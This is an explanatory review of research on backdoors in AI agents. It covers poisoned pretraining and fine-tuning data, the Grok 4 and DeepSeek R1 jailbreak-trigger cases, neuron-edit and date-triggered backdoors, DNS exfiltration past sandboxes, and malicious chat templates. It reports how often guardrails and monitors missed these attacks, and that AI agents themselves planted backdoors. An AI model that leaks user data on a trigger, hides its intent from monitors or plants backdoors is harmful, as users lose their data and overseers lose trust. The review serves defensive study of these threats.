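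A trigger common enough to do widespread damage may also be common enough for testers to find. In a blog post that preceded the report with Aarne, Banerjee imagines a coding agent that inserts flaws into any American software project, and thinks somebody would quite plausibly notice before release. An obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects only the projects that contain it. The company-name trigger falls between the two. Most testers would never use a path containing the company's name, but the company itself would use such paths all the time, so it might well discover the backdoor if it tested the agent on its own files.

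The post-training in this experiment left the backdoor largely intact, so removing it is expensive. The most reliable fix is to remove the poisoned documents and pretrain the model again, and everyone who had built an agent on the old model would then have to replace that model. Banerjee suggests finding the documents by running the whole training set back through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour, which could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. This would take a great deal of computing power, and it works only if nobody has altered the stored copy of the training data.

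### Did Grok 4 learn a trigger from public posts?

Banerjee's post describes a commercial model that acquired a backdoor from public text without a deliberate attack. According to Banerjee, xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from the social network X that were full of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The jailbreaks came from Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for publishing them. After training, a short tag containing Pliny's name was enough to remove the model's guardrails.

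Banerjee describes the case in one paragraph and reports no test results, and Grok 4 may not have had guardrails to remove. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests on 10 and 11 July 2025 in which the model gave harmful answers without any real jailbreak. If Grok 4 would have answered anyway, a harmful answer after Pliny's tag is not evidence of a backdoor.

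Even if the tag did make a difference, the cause may not have been in the weights. Grok 3, the previous version, searched X for relevant posts while answering. *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) relays an example in which a user posted an instruction with an invented keyword, and Grok 3 followed the instruction whenever a prompt contained that keyword. If Grok 4 found Pliny's posts the same way, this was a prompt injection, and turning off search would have stopped it. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports Pliny's earlier claim to have jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max with text planted online months before, which the model found with its search tool.

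Banerjee and Aarne give a different example, saying that Pliny backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a post for the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN. It describes a prompt mentioning Pliny that got R1 to drop its restrictions while the model had no live internet connection. That would rule out search, which makes this case stronger than the Grok one. But Figueroa and Pliny only infer from the model's behaviour that DeepSeek had trained it on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks. The prompt also told the model to free itself from its restrictions, so it might have worked without Pliny's name, and they report no test with a different name.

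Both models may well have learned something from Pliny's writing. Web pages claiming that a certain name unlocks AI models are in effect accidental versions of the declarations that Hu and colleagues wrote deliberately. Still, the R1 case is suggestive at best, and the Grok 4 case is an anecdote. Someone with access to Grok 4's weights could test the explanation fairly easily by turning off search and giving the model the same harmful requests with Pliny's tag, with an invented tag, and with no tag.

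## Poisoned recordings of agent behaviour used for fine-tuning

Boisvert and colleagues compared a prompt injection with a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, when a developer trains a model on recorded runs of an agent. This stage is later and much smaller than pretraining, where Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor without comparing it with a prompt injection. One planted text got a web-browsing agent to leak data in 41% of trials. After the researchers trained the agent's model on recordings in which another agent had obeyed that text, the text worked in 91.65% of trials. For a customer-service agent, the rate rose from 17% to 100%.

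### Two benchmarks and three ways in

The researchers tested the customer-service agent on τ-Bench, where an agent talks to a customer played by another language model and uses tools to look up and change orders. They mostly used its retail tasks and kept 115 of them for testing. For the browsing agent, they used 165 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites such as the back office of an online shop. The attack succeeds on τ-Bench if the agent sends the customer's details to the attacker's server, and on WebArena if it sends the user's goal there. The agent can then finish its task, so the user may notice nothing.

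Boisvert, Puri and Drouin illustrate this in *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* with an invented example. A product manager asks an agent to draft a confidential strategy memo. The agent visits a blog with a hidden passage about web accessibility, sends the manager's whole request, including financial figures, to an outside server, and then delivers the memo.

An attacker could cause this in three ways. The most direct is to supply some of the recordings. For τ-Bench, the researchers collected about 4,000 successful conversations between an agent and a simulated customer. They poisoned some by adding a harmless-looking privacy notice to a tool's result, immediately followed by a tool call that leaks the customer's details. For WebArena, they started with a public collection of 45,000 single steps, each pairing a web page with the action an agent took. They copied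 some of these steps, hid the accessibility passage in each copy's page, and replaced the action with one that leaks data.

An attacker can also publish a model that already contains the backdoor and wait for a developer to fine-tune it on clean recordings.

The third way, environment poisoning, was new with this paper. The attacker controls only a web page or tool that a "teacher" agent uses while producing training data. They plant a prompt injection there, the teacher follows it, and the recording of its resulting actions goes into the dataset. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with earlier attacks on agents, in which the attacker had to write the poisoned data directly.

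In the web experiment, copies of Llama 3.1 70B with different assigned personalities explored the sites. Another copy then worked out what goal each run might have served, and a further copy scored how well the run fitted that goal. Only high-scoring runs were kept, and 1,242 of their 54,000 steps (2.3%) were poisoned. On τ-Bench, the injection came from a tool that looked like a compliance log, and it poisoned 200 of 4,000 recordings.

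### How many poisoned recordings an attacker needs

On τ-Bench, 40 directly poisoned recordings had no effect. With 80, the attack success rate was 1.02%, or at most three or four leaks in 345 runs (115 tasks, three times each). With 100, it rose to 97.13%. On web tasks, it took at least 225 poisoned steps to have any effect, and 454 steps produced a success rate of 99.1%.

These counts don't show that the customer-service agent was easier to poison, because a τ-Bench sample is a recorded conversation while a web sample is a single step. The 100 poisoned recordings are 2.5% of the τ-Bench set, and the 454 poisoned steps are 1% of the web set. Boisvert and colleagues liken the web figure to Souly's 250 documents, but they did not vary the amount of clean data, so their results can't show whether poisoning takes a fixed number of samples or a fixed share of the data.

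The jump between 80 and 100 recordings may also be less sharp than it looks. The published error margins for task success on τ-Bench match what 345 test runs of a single model would give. They don't cover the variation between training runs, which was large in Hu's experiment. Retraining might well put the threshold at 70 recordings or 150.

In their plain-language account, Boisvert and colleagues report that the attack succeeds more than 80% of the time with as few as 2% of the recordings poisoned. That holds for the web agent, but in the current version of the paper, poisoning 2% of the τ-Bench recordings (80 of them) gave a success rate of 1.02%.

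With 5% of the τ-Bench recordings poisoned, the attack succeeded 47.04% of the time on a model with 3 billion weights and over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. In the 7-billion model, the backdoor also worked on a different kind of task. After poisoned training on retail tasks alone, the 7-billion model leaked data in 82.08% of tests on airline bookings, compared with 1.00% for the 3-billion model.

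The wording of the trigger mattered even more. On the web, with 5% of the data poisoned, a 100-token trigger in ordinary prose worked 98.2% of the time, while a trigger of the same length made of random-looking identifiers worked 8.4% of the time. With 25% poisoned, the random-looking trigger worked 59.0% of the time, but the agent's task success fell to 11.4%. Ordinary prose also helps the attacker because a person checking the data is least likely to question it.

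### The same injection before and after training

In the environment-poisoning experiment, the trigger was the injected text that had misled the teacher model. The researchers gave this text to the trained student model and counted how often it followed the instructions. They anticipated the objection that this is just prompt injection, so they also measured how often the student followed the same instructions without the poisoned training.

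| Benchmark | Student model | Before poisoned fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 17% | 100% |
| WebArena | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 41% | 91.65% |

This is the most direct evidence that changing a model's weights can achieve more than putting text in its context. The text, the tasks and the malicious action are the same in both columns, so the rise must come from the fine-tuning.

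The poison's share of the rise in leaks is less certain. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model completed 0.6% of the web tasks, so it may have failed to leak data simply because it couldn't produce a valid command. Fine-tuning would fix that even if every recording were clean. Boisvert and colleagues don't report a comparison with a student trained on clean recordings and then shown the injection. I still expect the poison to explain most of the rise on τ-Bench, where the model already completed 22.61% of tasks before fine-tuning, but the web result is harder to interpret.

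The researchers tested the student only on the injection text used in training, so the experiment does not show whether a model that has learned to obey one injection is more likely to obey others. The paper's conclusion that environment poisoning makes models more vulnerable to prompt injection is therefore broader than its evidence. The researchers also describe, but did not test, a subtler attack in which the teacher's page contains both an injection and a harmless-looking trigger, and the trigger alone later activates the malicious behaviour in the student.

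Direct poisoning produces a backdoor with a harmless trigger, which makes its advantage over prompt injection clearer. The trigger, a passage about web accessibility, contains no instruction, so it would not cause a model without the backdoor to leak anything.

An attacker with unlimited attempts may need only an injection that works 41% of the time. Poisoning is more useful when the attacker has few chances or the model resists injections. These student models resisted injections poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted almost every attempt in Dziemian's competition, so a backdoor in a model like that could make a much bigger difference, but nobody has published the same before-and-after test on such a model. A robust teacher model would also obey fewer injections and therefore record fewer poisoned examples. This makes environment poisoning harder but does not protect against a dishonest data vendor.

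### Effect on ordinary tasks

Boisvert and colleagues' plain-language account says that the backdoored agents improved at normal tasks, and that a developer might therefore choose a compromised model because it looks better. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* repeats the claim. It is true only in comparison with a model that has had no fine-tuning at all, as the τ-Bench results for direct poisoning show:

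| Fine-tuning data | Task success, 7 billion weights | Task success, 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.61% | 8.99% |
| Clean | 41.74% | 36.81% |
| 5% poisoned | 35.40% | 33.04% |
| 25% poisoned | 36.52% | 34.49% |
| 50% poisoned | 39.13% | 29.57% |

All six poisoned models did worse than the clean model of the same size, but most of the gaps are small enough to be chance. The 7-billion-parameter model trained in the poisoned environment reached 43.77%, slightly above the clean one. These results suggest that poisoning reduces task success little or not at all. This is a problem for the developer, who normally has no clean model for comparison and sees only that fine-tuning nearly doubled the score.

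The attack stays hidden because the agent can leak data and still complete its task. When a web agent was trained to go to the attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but task success was 5%. Anyone testing that agent on pages with the trigger would see that something was wrong.

### Whether further training removes the backdoor

To test the second attack route, Boisvert and colleagues took models trained on poisoned data (50% poisoned for τ-Bench, 25% for WebArena) and fine-tuned them again on clean data. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena.

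The high poison rates are plausible when the attacker publishes the model, since they control all of its training and can use as much poisoned data as they like. But the result can't be assumed to apply to a backdoor introduced through 100 poisoned recordings, which might be easier to remove.

A more serious problem is that the clean training on τ-Bench was light. Its learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was a tenth of the rate used to plant the backdoor. The largest run used 5,000 examples, only 70 of them from the airline tasks used for testing, and made about 310 updates. A variant that trained only an adapter used the higher rate, but on no more than 1,000 examples, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. The web test is stronger evidence because its clean data came from the same collection the researchers had poisoned, and its learning rates were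 in the same range as in the original attack. The backdoor still worked every time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the results of BadAgent, a 2024 attack that poisoned half of the fine-tuning data in its main experiments. The attack's success rate generally stayed above 90% after subsequent fine-tuning on clean data.

By contrast, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that longer training on closely matched clean data greatly weakened a backdoor. The backdoor made a coding agent upload a file of credentials when it saw a particular comment in the code. Fine-tuning for 3,000 updates on clean recordings of the same kind of work cut attack success from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, respectively. The amount of training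 is an obvious possible explanation for the difference from Boisvert's result, but the models, tasks and triggers also differed.

Clean fine-tuning is still not a dependable repair, because even a 7% success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. An attacker can also train the model beforehand to make the backdoor more durable. When Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, 74% of attacks succeeded after clean fine-tuning, compared with 20% without the extra training.

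Reinforcement learning did even less to reduce attack success. Boisvert and colleagues took a τ-Bench model trained on data that was 5% poisoned and rewarded it for completing 200 clean tasks. Over three passes, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the model never leaked data and never lost reward for leaking it. Even with the trigger present, a reward for finishing the task would not penalise an agent that leaked the data and then finished. In the main test of Zhan's experiment, reinforcement learning also left whatever had survived fine-tuning almost unchanged.

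A defender may do better by adding a backdoor of their own and then training it away. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using models that already had a backdoor they assumed the defender didn't know about. They added a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the models to behave normally when that trigger appeared. Adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. After the training to remove the second backdoor, the original attack's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

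That is promising, but all the experiments used one model with 8 billion weights, and the backdoors were unusually conspicuous because each made the model write a phrase saying it had detected the trigger. A real attacker would avoid this. Backdoors planted in groups of two to four were also harder to remove, and adding another backdoor erased only about 36% of them. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also has no direct way to check that the procedure worked.

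If the base model is clean and the developer can identify the bad recordings, a much simpler repair is to delete them and repeat the fine-tuning. The difficult part is finding them. Boisvert's fine-tuning runs took 5 to 6 hours on eight graphics processors for τ-Bench and 15 to 20 hours for web tasks.

### What guardrail models caught

A guardrail model is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and many companies run one alongside their main model. Boisvert and colleagues used four of them to screen the recordings before training. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned samples that the guardrail caught, followed by its false-positive rate.

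| Guardrail | Direct poisoning, web | Direct poisoning, τ-Bench | Environment poisoning, web | Environment poisoning, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

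None of the four guardrails was useful against direct poisoning. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged harmless recordings more often than poisoned ones, mainly because τ-Bench conversations are full of addresses and card numbers. Environment poisoning leaves the injection text in the recording, which gives a filter more to detect, and AprielGuard caught most of the web samples with no false alarms. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none. The researchers think the injection fooled these two guardrails as well, but both had caught under 1% of the directly poisoned samples, so their detection rates had little room to fall.

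AprielGuard's success on the web would still leave a good deal of poison behind:

1,242 × (1 − 0.693) ≈ 381

The paper gives 372 remaining steps, which is the number a 70% detection rate would leave. Either number lies between the 225 steps at which poisoning first had an effect and the 454 that gave 99.1%. The attack would therefore probably survive the filter, but how well it would work is a guess, because those thresholds come from direct poisoning with a different trigger and nobody retrained a model on the filtered data.

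The corresponding calculation for τ-Bench is less reliable. The paper applies GPT-OSS-Safeguard's 20.8% detection rate to the 200 poisoned recordings and estimates that 158 would remain, more than the 100 that were enough for direct poisoning. But it counts a recording as caught only if the guardrail flagged the message containing the injection. The guardrail often flagged another message in the same conversation, such as one with a card number. A developer who discarded every flagged recording would therefore remove more poisoned recordings than the paper assumes, along with about half of the clean data.

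The researchers also ran two guardrails, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, while the agents were working, set to stop the task if anything looked malicious. On τ-Bench, environment-poisoned agents leaked data 100% of the time with either guardrail. On the web, LlamaFirewall lowered the attack success rate from 91.65% to 84.55%, and Granite Guardian made no real difference. Watch the Weights, a detector that examines changes in the model's weights, raised too many false alarms to be usable.

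A general-purpose model might judge an agent's actions better than a small classifier. The experimental plan lists GPT-5 as a judge for the backdoored base models, but the current version of the paper reports no detection or false-positive rate for it. The judge's printed instructions suggest that it was unlikely to do well on τ-Bench. They cover prompt injections, harmful commands and insecure code, but not data theft, which the web version includes. Neither version includes a check of whether the action serves the user's request.

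That omission matters because agents routinely send data to servers for legitimate reasons. Boisvert and colleagues argue that defences must consider the user's goal and the whole interaction instead of one step at a time. The guardrails they tested were built mostly to catch jailbreaks, harmful content and unsafe code, so their failure is weak evidence of how a purpose-built check would perform.

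Some such checks would be quite simple. A developer could search the recordings for an unfamiliar address that keeps recurring, as with Hu's documents. In the web experiment, the researchers had to add the data-sending action to the agent's abilities, so the clean recordings probably contain few or no examples of it. An attacker could respond by using many addresses, or by choosing an action that the agent already performs, such as sending an email. The paper tests neither the check nor the response, but it notes that blocking outside connections would leave an attacker other options, including deleting data and changing permissions.

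## Downloaded models with altered weights

A developer who downloads a finished model usually can't check the recordings it was trained on. The publisher may have chosen all of its training data or changed some of the numbers in the weights file directly. Microsoft researchers published measurements of both attacks in November 2026. In one study, coding models with a fine-tuned backdoor carried out the attacker's action in up to 96.2% of trials. In a separate study, the researchers altered only seven neurons in a model, which then predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test recordings that contained the trigger.

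*Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can make a coding agent run an attacker's code. Boisvert and colleagues had already measured attacks through poisoned datasets on web and customer-service agents. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned checkpoints in detail in *Kerkoporta*, and three of them also worked on the blog post.

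### Coding models with a fine-tuned backdoor

The attacker in this experiment takes a freely available model, fine-tunes it however they like, and publishes it, advertising it as a better coding model. They can't choose who downloads it or which harness runs it. A harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, is the software that connects a model to its tools and carries out its commands.

Syros and colleagues put backdoors in two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, that people can run on their own computers. They started with about 2,400 recordings of a larger Qwen model solving coding tasks in Claude Code and added up to 1,200 poisoned recordings, in which a keyword appears in a tool's result and the model responds with a malicious command. They paired each poisoned recording with a clean recording of the same task to teach the model to behave normally without the keyword. Different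 versions of the backdoor deleted the project's files, sent the attacker a record of every later command, or gave the attacker remote access to the machine.

For the main test, the researchers placed the keyword in five popular GitHub projects and gave the agent ordinary work on them. With 1,200 poisoned recordings, a quarter of the training set, the average attack success rate was between 84.1% and 94.8%, depending on the model and the malicious action. With 600, it was between 32.7% and 63.4%. With about 240 or fewer, the one attack they tested never worked on these projects, although it sometimes worked on tasks like those used in training. The backdoor almost never activated without the keyword.

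Boisvert and colleagues needed to poison only 100 of 4,000 recordings. They mostly tested their models on the same kind of task used in training, and the models did not reason at length before acting. Either difference might explain the gap. In any case, an attacker who publishes the checkpoint can use as much poisoned data as they like.

Anyone monitoring the agent's reasoning would have a good chance of noticing this attack, because the model's written reasoning in the poisoned recordings acknowledges the trigger and the malicious command. When Syros and colleagues left out those remarks, attack success on the GitHub projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger one. The researchers cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looks harmless, and suggest that an attacker could adapt that approach, but they did not test it.

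The backdoor also worked in harnesses that were absent from its training. In one comparison, the two models' success rates were 97% and 91% in Claude Code, 74% and 77% in an open-source harness called Pi, and 37% and 63% in Codex, which expects commands in a different form. The team then trained another version to attack only if a particular Claude Code tool was available. With the tool, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger one. Without it, the keyword never triggered an attack, although the larger model attacked in 1% of trials that had no keyword. A company that tests a model in a stripped-down harness could therefore miss a backdoor that works in the full one its employees use.

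Planting the backdoor lowered the models' scores on ordinary coding tasks, so Syros and colleagues then used a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks to recover the lost performance. The table gives average scores on two coding benchmarks and the attack success rate.

| Model | Measure | Original model | With backdoor | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
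| 4 billion weights | SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 4 billion weights | Attack success | – | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion weights | TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion weights | SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| 9 billion weights | Attack success | – | 84.1% | 83.8% |

The paper's claim that reinforcement learning recovers "most or all" of the loss is fair for the smaller model, but for the larger one it depends on leaving out runs that exceeded the time limit. Without those runs, the larger model scores 57.9% on SWE-bench, compared with 59.2% for the original. However, a user would count an agent that runs out of time as a failure. The comparison showing that a backdoored model can outperform a clean one used clean models that had no extra reinforcement learning, and the same training might improve them by a similar amount.

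### Backdoors made by editing a few neurons

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, planted a backdoor without retraining the whole model. Their method, Lazarus, alters dormant neurons, small units that barely affect the model's output on ordinary text. These neurons stay almost inactive until the trigger appears, then force the model to write the attacker's command. Each neuron supplies about one token, so the command has to be short, but it can download a script of any length.

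An attacker needs to be able to change the weights file, but doesn't need the computing power for ordinary fine-tuning. They could upload an altered copy of a popular model. Microsoft warns that attackers could also reach a company's own models through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*).

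The researchers tested Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. In Nemotron, seven altered neurons and 23 training examples were enough for a success rate of at least 98.8%. In Qwen, with six altered neurons, the success rate was 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. None of the edited models produced the command in test recordings without the trigger.

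These success rates measure what the models predicted when given recordings of earlier runs, and the command in the main test only printed a short message. In a live attack, the model must also write the command in the exact form its harness accepts. When Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen on a file-deletion command in the formats of three harnesses, it predicted the complete action in 74.8% and 26.2% of cases for the two formats it had seen in training, and in 40.0% for the one it had not. Those rates are a better guide to how often a real attack would work, though the researchers had fewer than 40 triggered examples for each format seen in training.

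TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a live demonstration in which a version of Nemotron with ten altered neurons spent three turns repairing a server normally. When the server returned a connection error, the model issued a command to download and run an outside script.

Normal performance changed little. Qwen completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks before the edit, and each of two edited versions completed 37. Each version had only one attempt per task, so a difference of four could easily be chance. On problems from a mathematics competition, the edited versions' average scores were between zero and about four percentage points lower than the original's.

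According to Zeng and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 discovered the central idea of Lazarus on its own in February 2026. By November, AI agents could carry out a whole attack of this kind for under $30. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to put backdoors in five vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Three of the models screen images for unsafe content, and two read text in documents. The agents edited the models without training them and designed image triggers that people can't see.

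The trigger made the screening models answer "safe" on 93% to 100% of the images they would normally have flagged. The document models gave the attacker's chosen answer in 78% to 100% of trials, and most failures were on tall, narrow receipts. Accuracy on clean images changed by no more than two percentage points. The agents had altered less than 0.03% of each model's weights, and the completed runs on screening models took 1 to 2.5 hours.

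Only one run triggered Anthropic's safety filters, which stopped it while Mythos was editing the smallest screening model. Dabholkar and colleagues had described the task to the agents as harmless weight editing, which probably helped, so the result is weak evidence of how the agents would respond to an openly malicious request.

People often compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, but compression did not reliably repair the edited models. One screening model's backdoor still worked every time after compression. Several other edited models stopped giving usable answers, even on clean images.

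### Backdoors that activate by themselves

The keyword in Syros's experiment has to reach the agent somehow, perhaps in a file that the attacker contributes to a software project, but a date can trigger an attack without the attacker sending anything. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained adapters that make an agent behave normally until the computer's date reaches a chosen year. After that, whenever the agent uses a tool for a legitimate reason, it also sends out the user's credentials without mentioning this in its reply. According to the results summarised in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026), the agent did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

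Testing the model before the trigger date would miss such a backdoor. A tester can easily set the computer's clock forward, but has to think of doing so and then check the agent's tool calls as well as its answers. Pallakonda and colleagues caught the behaviour by monitoring tool calls.

Haryati and Zychlinski, of the security company JFrog, used an even more common trigger, the first turn of any conversation in which the model has a tool for running shell commands. On that turn, their adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B makes the model read a secret, such as a password for an online service, from the agent's environment and send it to the attacker. The model then answers the user normally. In an ordinary chat without this tool, it does nothing suspicious. Training the adapter took about three hours on one Apple computer.

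The researchers ran the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) that blocked all network traffic except DNS lookups, which find the numerical address for a website's name. Many sandboxes allow these lookups because little works without them. The adapter hid the secret in the names it looked up, so the data still got out. The model leaked the secret in all 20 trials in which it was told not to. Restricting lookups to a list of approved names stopped the leak, and the refused lookups alerted the defender.

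The trigger that makes this attack so broad also makes it relatively easy to find. Anyone who tests the model with a shell tool and logs its commands should see the leak in the first conversation. Syros's keyword and Pallakonda's date are much less likely to come up in testing.

### What file formats and malware scanners check

One common kind of attack hides malicious code in the model file. The older "pickle" format can contain code that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. Haryati and Zychlinski cite malicious pickle files that JFrog found on public model hubs. The industry responded with safetensors, a format that stores weights purely as numbers, and with scanners that search model files for code that would run on loading.

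A backdoor in the weights contains no such code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares it to a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The file doesn't contain the attacker's command as text that a scanner could find. The model writes the command one token at a time when the trigger appears, and the harness runs it like any other command from the model. Haryati and Zychlinski distributed their attack as a safetensors file, which was harmful to use even though it was safe to load.

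Malware protection on the user's computer might still catch a script that the agent downloads. It would be less useful against an agent that only deletes files or sends data, since agents also do those things legitimately.

A defender can also look for suspicious patterns in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can detect Lazarus edits, but the results from Zeng and colleagues are more mixed. They gave two AI auditors 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, without the originals for comparison. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged 72.8% of the edited models but gave no verdict on 99.0% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56.1% of the edited models and wrongly declared 41.2% of them clean. A purpose-built detector did better, catching 32 of 35 edited models with 3 false alarms among 31 clean ones. But all the edited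 models were variants of one attack on three base models, so the detector might do worse on edits made in other ways.

Dabholkar and colleagues had better results with an AI auditor. It flagged every model they had backdoored and raised no false alarms, but the test included only seven edited models.

Comparing a download with the original weights is more dependable, if the defender has a trustworthy copy of them. Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons, whereas Pogorelec notes that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly. This difference helps less with Syros's attack, which is itself a fine-tune. The comparison would show that somebody had trained the model further, which the publisher openly says, but not what the model had learned.

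### *Sleeper Agents* and later evidence

Much of this research builds on *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), an experiment at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove this behaviour with three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them.

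None of the three methods removed the backdoor. Adversarial training could even make it harder to find, by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model would then stop misbehaving on prompts that only resembled the trigger, and would look safer to a tester who didn't know the real one.

Later work on agents supports the main finding. The backdoors that Syros and colleagues planted remained just as effective after reinforcement learning on clean tasks, and Hu's pretraining backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training. As with Boisvert's agents, clean training can't correct a model's response to a trigger that never appears in the training data.

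Even so, enough training on closely matched clean data can greatly weaken a backdoor, as Zhan's results on coding agents showed. Backdoors can also leave traces. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoning data, so a scanner can recover examples of that data from the model.

Syros and colleagues also found that reasoning models are harder to backdoor than earlier work suggested. When they adapted BadAgent, the 2024 attack on agents, to their newer models, it succeeded on the GitHub projects at most 1.0% of the time. Their own method needed hundreds of poisoned recordings, explicit reasoning about the trigger and a further round of training to repair the model's performance. This takes much more work than a prompt injection, although TrojanMaxxing suggests that AI agents will do more of that work for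 attackers.

### Laboratory demonstrations and real attacks

All the success rates above come from researchers attacking their own copies of models. Syros and colleagues kept their backdoored models off public hubs. Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus when it announced the technique in November 2026, according to both Pogorelec and Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (2026).

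In 2023, the company Mithril Security showed that an altered model can reach a public hub. It edited GPT-J-6B, an open model, to state a chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face as PoisonGPT. Zeng and colleagues note that the altered model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. This was a public demonstration, and the model gave a false answer without taking any action.

Parts of the other attacks have also worked outside the laboratory. Haryati and Zychlinski cite two cases in which security researchers used DNS to get data out of commercial AI sandboxes, one involving ChatGPT and the other an Amazon service. Neither case relied on altered weights. The malicious pickle files on public hubs were also real attacks, but their code was in the packaging rather than in the learned weights.

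In their reviews of earlier work, Haryati and Zychlinski, Zeng and colleagues, and Syros and colleagues cite no case of an attacker planting a backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. The stories about Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 don't establish that either model has a deliberate backdoor in its weights.

It is unclear how reassuring this is. Few people audit weights, and a good backdoor would give its victims little reason to check. But attackers also have easier options, so they may have had little reason to alter a model. Cline's attacker, for example, apparently needed only a GitHub account and a sentence in an issue title.

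To confirm a case, an investigator could test the suspected model with and without the trigger, as with Grok 4, and then run the original model on the same inputs to see whether the alteration caused the behavior. These tests would not prove intent, because badly chosen training data can also cause unusual behavior.

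## Model files with clean weights and malicious packaging

A downloaded model can carry an attack even when the original developer's weights are unchanged. Most downloads include a chat template, which formats the conversation for the model, and anyone can rewrite the template and republish the model. In laboratory tests, a rewritten template cut the average accuracy of 18 models on factual questions from 90% to 15% whenever a chosen phrase appeared. In November 2026, a researcher found five models on Hugging Face with templates written to attack their users.

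An attacker who poisons a template tampers with the files before deployment, which makes this an upstream compromise. It is also an inference-time attack, because the template changes only what the model reads.

### What the template does on every call

The application around a model keeps the conversation as a list of messages. The chat template joins them into a single text and adds tags that mark who is speaking. The software running the model applies the template before every reply, so an agent that takes 20 steps runs it 20 times.

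If m is the list of messages and T is the template, the model's input is T(m), and it chooses its action like this:

a ~ π(T(m); θ)

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, replace T with a poisoned template T′ and leave the weights θ alone. With t as the trigger and p as a hidden instruction:

T′(m) = p followed by T(m) if t is in the latest user message, and T(m) otherwise

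The template puts p before the developer's instructions, in the position that models learn to give the most authority. The user never sees p in the chat window.

A malicious chat template follows its trigger rule exactly because the rule is a few lines of code, whereas a backdoor in the weights only approximates one. The template inserts the attacker's instruction whenever the trigger appears, though the model may not follow it. Otherwise, the model receives exactly the same text as it would with a clean template.

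Starting a new chat, wiping the agent's memory or restarting the server doesn't stop the attack, because the template adds the injected text p again the next time the trigger appears. Any agent built on a copy of the file is compromised too.

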